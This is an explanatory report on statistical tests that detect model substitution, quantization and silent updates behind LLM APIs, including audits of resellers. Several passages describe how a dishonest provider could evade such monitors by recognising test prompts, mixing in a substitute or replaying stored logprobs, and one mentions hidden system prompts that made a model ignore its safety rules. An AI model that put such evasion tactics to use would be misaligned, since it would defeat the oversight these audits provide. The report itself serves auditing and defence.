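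Kübler and colleagues criticize using a fixed threshold, such as ignoring any loss of accuracy up to 2 points, in place of a statistical test. In one of their experiments, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points. The 2-point rule would have dismissed this loss, even though one that large would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. Comparing a confidence interval for the loss with the largest loss the user would accept avoids this problem, because the interval accounts for noise.

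A tolerance for the average doesn't limit flips that cancel out, as most of them did in the Google Cloud Vision update. A company whose software depends on particular prompts may want a second limit, on the share of flips. That limit can't be zero, because flips also occur when the model hasn't changed. The company first has to measure how often its prompts flip in that case.

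## Can an outsider tell from text alone whether an API serves the same model?

An outsider with trustworthy answers for comparison can usually tell from text alone that a provider has swapped in an entirely different model. Lighter changes such as 8-bit quantization often go undetected, and a provider can hide even a large difference by sending only some requests to another model.

Comparing two endpoints is the same statistical problem as comparing one endpoint at two times. The tester collects answers from a reference, with distribution P, and from the endpoint under test, with distribution Q. The reference can be a copy of the published weights on the tester's own machine, the developer's official API, or the same endpoint a month ago. The null hypothesis is again that P = Q, here for every prompt in the test. A tester who fails to reject it has learned nothing about other prompts.

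Simple checks of whether an API serves the same model work poorly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked open models to identify themselves. The answers gave at best the model's family and developer, and a system prompt that identified the model as Llama usually changed them. Benchmarks barely separated the original models from 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Classifiers trained on thousands of answers from each version did no better than guessing. Comparing texts word for word can instead signal a difference when the model is the same. On 100 prompts without random sampling, the APIs' output never exactly matched the output of the team's own copies of the same models.

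### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between two sets of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It sets the similarity of answers within each set against their similarity across the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

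Each 𝔼 is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the kernel k is a measure of similarity. Of the kernels that Gao and colleagues tried, the best was related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It counts the positions at which they agree:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

L is the maximum length, and the test pads shorter answers.

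Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "red fox", "red fox" and "red hen", the API answers with "red hen", "old hen" and "old hen", and each word is one token. The three pairs within the reference set agree in 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3. The API's set has the same average. The nine pairs across the two sets agree in 6 positions in total, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

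To judge whether 4/3 is unusually large, the tester pools the six answers and splits them into two groups of three in every possible way. If both sets came from the same distribution, every split would be equally likely. Of the 20 splits, 4 give an MMD of at least 4/3, so the permutation p-value is 0.2. Three answers from each source cannot give a p-value below 0.1, because swapping the two groups leaves the MMD unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 splits always reach the observed value. With hundreds of answers there are too many splits to try, so the tester uses a random sample of them.

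In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia text, and they sampled an average of 10 answers per prompt. They altered five open models by quantizing them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a change, was 77.4%. It detected 4-bit versions at least 89% of the time, but its detection rate for 8-bit versions ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for the two 70B models. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

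After only 42 steps of fine-tuning on programming examples, Llama 3 8B continued Wikipedia text differently enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time. An update aimed at one task may therefore be detectable with unrelated prompts.

The Hamming kernel treats each position separately, so it can't detect a difference that lies only in how words are combined. If one model answers "red fox" half the time and "old hen" the other half, while another answers "red hen" and "old fox" equally often, their MMD is zero however many answers the tester collects. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect the difference, but it needs far more data because long answers rarely repeat exactly.

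### Llama endpoints against the published weights

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints. Most audits cost a few cents, and none more than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers also looked less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature could explain, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity used different weights. A pass is not proof of unaltered weights either. Together AI disclosed that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and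 states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

The distance also doesn't predict quality well. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD between endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were.

Small differences in formatting can also cause a rejection. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date into the prompt. Gao and colleagues found from mismatched token counts that the providers weren't using this template, and changed their reference to match the providers. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template with the date. A tester comparing answers from before and after the switch might have detected a change even if the weights had stayed the same.

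Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, and the Hamming test rejected the endpoint every time. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Comparing choices from a short list

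Limiting the model to a few possible answers avoids both the blind spot and most of the trouble with formatting. *AgentProv* (2026) does this with an AI agent's choice of tools. Because the list of tools is finite and the kernel counts only identical choices, enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the agent picks each tool.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler prompts in a method called distributional fingerprint auditing. The tester uses five prompts, three in English and two in Chinese, to ask the model for a random choice from a list of options such as letters, numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ between models. The tester stores 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted endpoint, then collects 50 answers to each from the endpoint under test, for a total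 of 250 requests. Answers that break the rules go into a separate category.

For each prompt, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed counts O with the counts E that would be expected if both endpoints had the same preferences:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Suppose the trusted endpoint chose A 600 times and B 400 times, while the other chose A 20 times and B 30 times. A makes up 59% of the pooled answers, so the second endpoint should have chosen A about 29.5 times and B about 20.5 times. Adding up the four terms gives χ² ≈ 7.9 and a p-value of 0.005.

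The Cauchy combination test then merges the p-values from the J prompts:

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The tangent turns a small p-value into a large number and a p-value of 0.5 into zero. If the prompt above gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 12.7 and the combined p-value is 0.025. One prompt can therefore reveal a difference even if the other four show nothing. For small p-values, the approximation still works when results from different prompts are dependent, which can happen when requests share servers.

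The formula has a weakness with p-values close to 1, which it turns into large negative numbers. The published procedure assigns a p-value of exactly 1 to any prompt on which both endpoints always give the same single answer. Unless the software handles that case separately, one such prompt would cancel any evidence from the other four.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by substituting each model for each of the others. They ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 resulting pairs. For most pairs, the average p-value was between 0.0001, the lowest value the procedure allows, and 0.001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. When no model was substituted, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6.

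For four of the models, the paper also reports that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. This figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because the honest case makes up only one-sixteenth of it. A false alarm rate of 5% would lower it by 0.3 points.

An audit of these four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference answers cost between $0.06 and $0.96. The tester can save money by reusing the reference answers in later audits, but if the developer updates the model in the meantime, an honest reseller that passes on the new version may fail the audit.

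After a rejection, the tester can try to identify the substitute by finding the model whose stored preferences make the observed answers most likely. In simulations, this method picked the right model from 15 candidates 98% of the time with five answers per prompt and 99.9% of the time with ten. Miao and colleagues drew the simulated answers from the same stored preferences they used for identification and always included the true substitute among the candidates, but neither condition is guaranteed with a real reseller.

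### The same model with different settings

Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings in 26 ways, though not every change was possible for all four models. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits, but the other three models often failed under some of these changes. Instructions about style or format, such as a request for JSON, made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under larger changes, such as a persona or a preference for the last option.

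Whether such a rejection is a false alarm depends on why the test was run. A developer whose software has stopped working would want to know about a changed system prompt. But a rejection can't show that the model itself is different, which someone would need to know before accusing a reseller of fraud.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, designed a test for the second purpose. They ask for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, such as the height of a little-known mountain. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. For some facts between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, and other models answer differently. On such questions, four reference models repeated their earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of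 the time.

The tester first measures how often the reference model disagrees with its own stored answers and takes a cautious upper limit for that rate. The endpoint fails if it disagrees with those answers significantly more often than this limit. Across 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

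Fang and colleagues then varied the system prompt, the temperature and the added background text. Their test gave no false alarms in 30 trials with the right model, while Model Equality Testing rejected that model in 29. This is the team's own comparison, and 30 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Model Equality Testing is also meant to react to changed settings like these.

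A good fingerprint identifies a model despite edits to its prompt or even some further training, while a good change detector reacts to those changes. Zhu and colleagues make this point about fingerprinting in general. A silent update can therefore leave a fingerprint intact. For example, an endpoint may still pass the test of obscure facts after its provider has rewritten the system prompt in a way that every user notices.

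### Ranking each answer against a local copy

When the weights are public, the tester can learn more from each request. Zhu and colleagues send each prompt to the API once and generate 100 answers to it with their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how far down its tokens usually fall in the local model's list of likely next tokens. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.37. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

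The rank-based test detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, and it usually detected 4-bit versions better than the MMD test did. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. The rank-based test can't be used for GPT or Claude because their weights are not public.

| Test | What the tester needs | Sent to the endpoint per audit | Effect of a changed system prompt |
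|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the published weights, a trusted endpoint or an earlier date | About 250 requests | Usually rejects |
| Distributional fingerprints | A trusted endpoint | 250 requests | Often rejects, depending on the model |
| Rank-based test | A local copy of the weights | 100 requests | Rejects for hidden jailbreak prompts |
| Obscure facts | A trusted endpoint | Roughly 100 to 700 questions, up to ten per request | Rarely rejects |

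### Mixed routing

A provider can make all these tests weaker by sending only a share *r* of requests to a substitute S and the rest to the advertised model. The answers then come from a mixture, and the distance shrinks with the square of the share:

$$Q=(1-r)P+rS\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,S)$$

If one request in five goes to the substitute, the MMD is only 4% of what it would be after a complete swap, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues found that when 8-bit versions of Llama 70B models supplied 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. An honest provider can also produce such a mixture by rolling out an update gradually.

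More distinctive substitutes are easier to detect. By asking each group of questions twice, Fang and colleagues could detect a cheap substitute 95% of the time once it handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of a similar class, the share had to reach 22% to 55%. These figures come from replaying stored answers, and the team did not test live mixed routing.

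Miao and colleagues estimate the share of requests that go to the substitute by finding the mixture that best fits the observed answers. When the true share was one half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. These results also came from simulations, which assumed that every request had the same chance of going to the substitute.

A dishonest provider could instead recognize the test and send only its requests to the genuine model. Fifty requests to pick a letter from the same list would be easy to spot. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions for each audit, and Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations, sending each only once. This makes the tests harder to recognize, but neither team claims that its method would catch a provider who knows exactly how it works. Cryptographic proofs could rule out this evasion,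 but only with the provider's cooperation.

### Resellers

Resellers offer many companies' models through one API, and they can increase their profit by charging for an expensive model while serving a cheap one. According to Miao and colleagues, the 2026 measurement study *Real Money, Fake Models* found that false claims about models were common enough among unofficial resellers to threaten the reproducibility of research.

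Fang and colleagues audited resellers with their questions about obscure facts. The main results cover 28 endpoints on six unnamed platforms. Seven endpoints failed, six of which were sold as Claude models. If all 28 had served the advertised models, a false alarm rate of 5% would have produced one or two failures. On one platform, the answers from the endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference answers on 47.9% of the questions, while repeated answers from the reference differed from each other on 4.3%.

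Price also seemed to matter. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive one failed on one. This is consistent with some resellers substituting cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues don't claim to have proved fraud. They call the method a screening test and say that finding the cause of a mismatch would take independent evidence.

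A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those of the official API. For a closed model on the developer's own API, the only reference is the endpoint's earlier answers, so the tester must have saved some before the change. Comparing whole answers often enough to date a change is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues consider Model Equality Testing too costly for continuous monitoring, and their own methods use logprobs or prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely.

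## How cheaply can an endpoint be watched around the clock?

Checking an endpoint every hour can cost as little as 14 cents a year if the API returns logprobs. If it returns only text, hourly checks cost about two dollars a year at the same prices. Testers keep the cost this low by sending very short prompts and requesting one output token.

Benchmarks are too expensive to run around the clock. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a 2025 project that tested five models on a standard set of questions four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

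### Tracking logprobs

In logprob tracking, the tester sends the letter "x" and asks for one token and the logprobs of the most likely candidates. Those logprobs vary between identical requests even if the provider has changed nothing, so the tester repeats the request and compares averages.

Suppose the tester has N readings from each of two periods. For each token *i* that appears in any of them, the tester calculates its average logprob in the first period, ā⁽¹⁾, and in the second, ā⁽²⁾. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all n tokens:

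$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If one token's average logprob moves from −0.31 to −0.36 and another's from −1.31 to −1.21, S is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. APIs list only the most likely tokens, so a token may appear in some readings but not in others. When a token is missing, the tester uses the lowest logprob in that reading, since the token's actual logprob can't be higher.

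A permutation test, like the one for whole answers, shows whether 0.075 is more than ordinary fluctuation.

A one-letter prompt such as "x" can reveal a change unrelated to the prompt, because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights. Of the 16 prompts Chauvin and colleagues compared, the longest, at 33 tokens, had an ROC AUC only about 0.01 higher than that of "x".

### A benchmark of small changes

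To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each, 290 in total, by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to its weights. The changes range from tiny to drastic. The lightest fine-tuning uses a single conversation between a user and GPT-4, and the heaviest uses 512.

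They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a simple benchmark of 100 algebra questions from MMLU. Each test used ten answers per prompt from the original model and ten from the copy.

| Method | Prompts | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
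| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for one answer to each prompt every hour, so collecting the ten answers for one side of a test takes ten hours.

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores don't show which detector is better. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage when the changes are small. It reached an AUC of 0.9 even for copies missing about one weight in a thousand, the smallest deletion in the benchmark. The algebra questions reached that level only when one weight in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were missing.

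All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how small the change is. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the combined weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

TinyChange has no quantized copies, rewritten system prompts or new serving software, so the scores don't measure how well the methods detect those changes. Its largest model is also small by commercial standards.

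### 37 alarms and no answer key

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each hour, they calculated S between two adjacent windows of 24 readings, in effect comparing one day with the next. They reported a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values.

Twelve standard deviations doesn't correspond to any known false alarm rate, because consecutive values of S share almost all their readings, so they rise and fall together, and they need not follow a normal distribution. The minimum of 1.0 probably also removed much of the sensitivity that the method had shown on TinyChange, so small updates could easily have gone unreported.

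The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks AI had the highest rate, at 2.2 per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. This is partly because companies that host such models ran about 80% of the endpoints, but their rate was also higher, at about 1.1 per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together.

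The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes. They were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so if the true rate were 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none. The result also covers only models that return logprobs, such as GPT-4.1 and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Azure's GPT-4o endpoint did have a suspected change.

The study had no ground truth, and none of the providers' replies confirmed a change. So we can't tell how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many changes the rule missed.

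On Crusoe's endpoint for DeepSeek R1, a different token became the most likely, which is hard to explain as noise. Two of the alarms on free endpoints had a counterpart on the paid endpoint for the same model, which also suggests a real change at the provider. On one Chutes endpoint, however, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

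### Why a tie between two tokens is so sensitive

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method for these endpoints, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied or almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

Suppose two tokens have the same score, so the model picks each half the time, and an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025. Detecting that change from text with 80% power would take about 630,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises the probability to 0.99995, and a few answers are enough to show that the second token has disappeared. If the first token had already been well ahead, a low temperature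 would have hidden the change, because the model would have picked that token almost every time both before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h,\qquad \Sigma(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

Here *h* is the direction in which the update moves the model's parameters, and J_z describes how strongly the parameters affect each token's score. Σ(p) describes how much the choice of token varies from one answer to the next. With only two candidate tokens, the formula reduces to

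$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where *p* is the probability of the first token and δ is the rate at which the update changes the gap between the two scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of 1/T². Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises p(1 − p)/T² from 0.25 to 25 for a tie, but cuts it from 0.20 to 0.005 when one token leads by a single point.

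Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes and large samples, this ratio determines how often the best possible test misses a change of a given size at a fixed false alarm rate.

Exact ties should be almost impossible because scores can take so many values. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and serving noise, which can tip a near-tie either way even at temperature zero. A provider that switched to fully deterministic serving would therefore probably remove the border inputs at temperature zero. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls it a mystery that many endpoints behave differently at zero than at temperatures just above it.

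### Finding the ties

The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce at least two different answers. If two tokens are exactly tied, the three answers are all the same a quarter of the time, so the search misses some border inputs. Sending each prompt more often would waste requests on prompts that always give the same answer. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, finding one takes about 399 requests with up to three tries per prompt and 456 with up to four.

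Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints covering 78 models and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. They included only endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, which excluded most flagship models. An earlier search that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 found dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own endpoint but none in almost 15,000 requests to Amazon's endpoint for the same model.

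Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, but only 1.07 times the usual odds on an endpoint for a different model. The tester therefore has to search each endpoint separately, and may have to search again after the endpoint changes.

### What three new answers can show

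Once the tester has a border input, they collect *n₁* reference answers, and later *n₂* new ones. The support test compares the sets of tokens that appear in the two samples. It reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. If *k* tokens are tied and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

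The probability of missing a change is at most

$$q_1^{\,n_1}\,q_2^{\,n_2}$$

where *q₁* is the share of the old version's tied tokens that are also among the new version's, and *q₂* is the reverse.

Chauvin and colleagues used 50 reference answers and 3 new ones in their experiments. With two tied tokens, the 50 reference answers will almost certainly include both. A real collapse to one token would almost never escape detection, since *q₁* is 1/2 and (1/2)⁵⁰ is practically zero. But using only three new answers causes false alarms, because all three will be the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% even if nothing has changed.

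Using more prompts helps only if the tester combines their results sensibly. The paper's pseudocode reports a change as soon as any one prompt fails the support test. With five independent prompts, each with a 25% chance of failing when nothing has changed, this rule would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. The probability that all five fail by chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, over the prompts. If a prompt's old answers were split evenly between two tokens, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. An unchanged endpoint therefore averages 0.25, and an endpoint where each prompt now always returns the same one of its two old tokens averages 0.5.

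On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 per year. Model Equality Testing at a temperature of zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 per year to reach 0.88. Each request costs about the same in this method as in logprob tracking, but the $2.20 covers a full set of 15 answers every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking covers a single hourly reading.

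### Eight changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints in this way, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. If the ties were exact, all five prompts would collapse by chance in about one of the 1,219 daily checks, so the requirement of several consecutive days matters. The rule can miss a real change if each prompt collapses to the token that was already slightly ahead, because the average then ends up just below 0.5.

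They found eight changes, one of which matches a redirect listed in Together AI's documentation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Software that used the old name would have received answers from the new model without any edit to its code.

Two more of the eight affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have done something similar, though Together AI's changelog is weak evidence for that. The remaining five are unexplained.

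### A monitor with fixed prompts

A tester can avoid searching for border inputs by using the same prompts on every endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends 800 requests of a few tokens each, converts the answers into embeddings, and compares them with a stored baseline. That is far more than the 15 requests B3IT uses, but the prompts remain usable after a change.

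Leshin and colleagues tested it on models they hosted themselves. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after each change. It took 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

During live monitoring in December 2025, the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change on an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The month before, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 had triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, had triggered none. DeepInfra may have kept changing its system, but routing requests among machines with different setups could produce the same pattern. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it hard to distinguish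 a change from constant instability.

### How providers can block or evade the monitors

Logprob tracking is unavailable for many of the best-known models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides no logprobs for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided any, and Google returns only the top 20. One likely reason is to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. Logprobs make this easier because they carry more information than text.

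Border inputs don't require logprobs, but the tester must be able to read the first token the model generates. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show only summaries of it. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't use their method on Amazon's endpoints for two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, because Amazon hid the reasoning. The tester can turn reasoning off on some endpoints, but is then monitoring a mode that customers may not use.

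A provider can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Chauvin and colleagues don't say why. At the prices in their paper, this minimum would raise the yearly cost of hourly readings from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

Deliberate evasion is harder to counter, as it is for tests of model identity, and an hourly request consisting of "x" is especially easy to recognize. A dishonest provider could also store the old logprobs for short prompts and keep returning them. The tester could respond with longer or more varied prompts, which would cost more. Chauvin and colleagues argue that evasion could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. They haven't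 tested their methods against a provider that tries to evade them.

Even an honest provider can make changes that these monitors miss. A change that only shortens replies, for example, might not affect the first token, though Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare. The monitors would also miss a router that diverts only suspected hacking requests, because it wouldn't divert "x", and a test through the API can't detect a new system prompt in the provider's app.

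### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't show what caused a change or how much it matters, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap monitors to decide when to run more thorough tests. At their prices, the full comparison on 100 algebra questions costs about 75 cents, so running it after each alarm would cost most testers less than a dollar a year per endpoint. A company could do the same with its own prompts if it had saved answers from before the change.

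## When should a stream of measurements raise an alarm?

A company that tests its model every day at the 5% level will soon get a false alarm. If the model never changes and the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

and the company should expect about 18 false alarms in a year. It could divide the 5% by 30 and report a change only when p falls below 0.0017, but that would lower the power, and the protection would end after 30 days. Pooling all the data so far and testing again each day doesn't solve the problem either. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample size will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream.

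Open-ended monitoring therefore needs different measures of error. The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that an average run length of 100 corresponds to a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

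### Control charts

The engineer Walter Shewhart devised control charts in the 1920s to monitor factory production. The operator plots a measurement at regular intervals and investigates any point outside fixed limits, usually set three standard deviations above and below the baseline average.

Suppose a model normally refuses 5% of a company's prompts, and the company sends it 200 random prompts a day. The model refuses an average of 10 prompts a day, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. An upper limit three standard deviations above the average is 19.2, so the company investigates any day with 20 or more refusals. An unchanged model reaches 20 by chance about once in 375 days.

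If the refusal rate doubles to 10%, slightly more than half of all days will have at least 20 refusals, so the company will probably detect the change within two days. A rise to 7% takes two weeks to detect on average. The company sees about 14 refusals a day instead of 10, but the alarm rule checks each day's count separately, so a run of moderately high counts doesn't trigger it.

### Adding up the evidence

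In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a rule that accumulates evidence from one observation to the next. It is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

$$C_t=\max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right),\qquad C_0=0$$

Here p₀(x) is the probability of observation x before the change, and p₁(x) is its probability afterwards. The tester raises an alarm when the sum C reaches a threshold h.

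If the baseline refusal rate is 5% and the rate to detect is 10%, each refusal adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to the running sum, and each answer adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. Three refusals in a row raise the sum from zero to 2.08, and 39 answers bring it back to zero. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't create a deficit that delays detection of a later change.

A threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average of at least e^9.21 ≈ 10,000 queries between false alarms. Once the refusal rate is 10%, the sum rises by about 0.0207 per query on average, so it reaches the threshold after roughly 9.21/0.0207 ≈ 450 queries.

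*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the general bounds for a threshold *h*: the run length is at least e^h, and the delay is about *h* divided by the average gain per observation after the change. Raising the threshold therefore increases the guaranteed run length exponentially but the delay only linearly. In the refusal example, multiplying the guaranteed interval between false alarms by ten adds only about 110 queries to the delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same run length has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the tester knows both distributions.

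The size of the change affects detection delay more. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the delay grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The guarantee of 10,000 queries is very cautious here, since the actual average run length is several hundred thousand. A threshold of about 5 would bring it down to 10,000 and cut the delay to a little over 200 queries. A tester can find such a threshold by simulation, but only with an accurate estimate of the baseline rate. If the true baseline rate is 7% instead of 5%, even the threshold of 9.21 produces a false alarm about every 3,500 queries. A baseline estimated from 400 answers has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so an error of that size is plausible.

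The calculation also assumes that each query has the same 5% chance of a refusal, whatever came before. A monitor that sends the same 100 prompts in the same order violates this assumption. If the five prompts that the model always refuses come one after another, they add 3.5 to the sum in every round. Drawing the prompts at random from a large pool avoids the problem.

### Jumps and slow drift

CUSUM is designed to detect a jump from one known rate to another. In the refusal example, the sum tends to rise only when the refusal rate is above 7.2%. Suppose small updates raise the rate by 0.1 percentage points a day, starting from 5%. The rate stays below 7.2% for the first 22 days, and the sum keeps returning to zero, which discards the early evidence of drift.

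A lower target speeds up detection of smaller jumps. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with a target of 7% and the same false alarm rate as the control chart would detect a jump to 7% in about six days instead of 14. It would detect a jump to 10% slightly more slowly than a CUSUM with a target of 10%.

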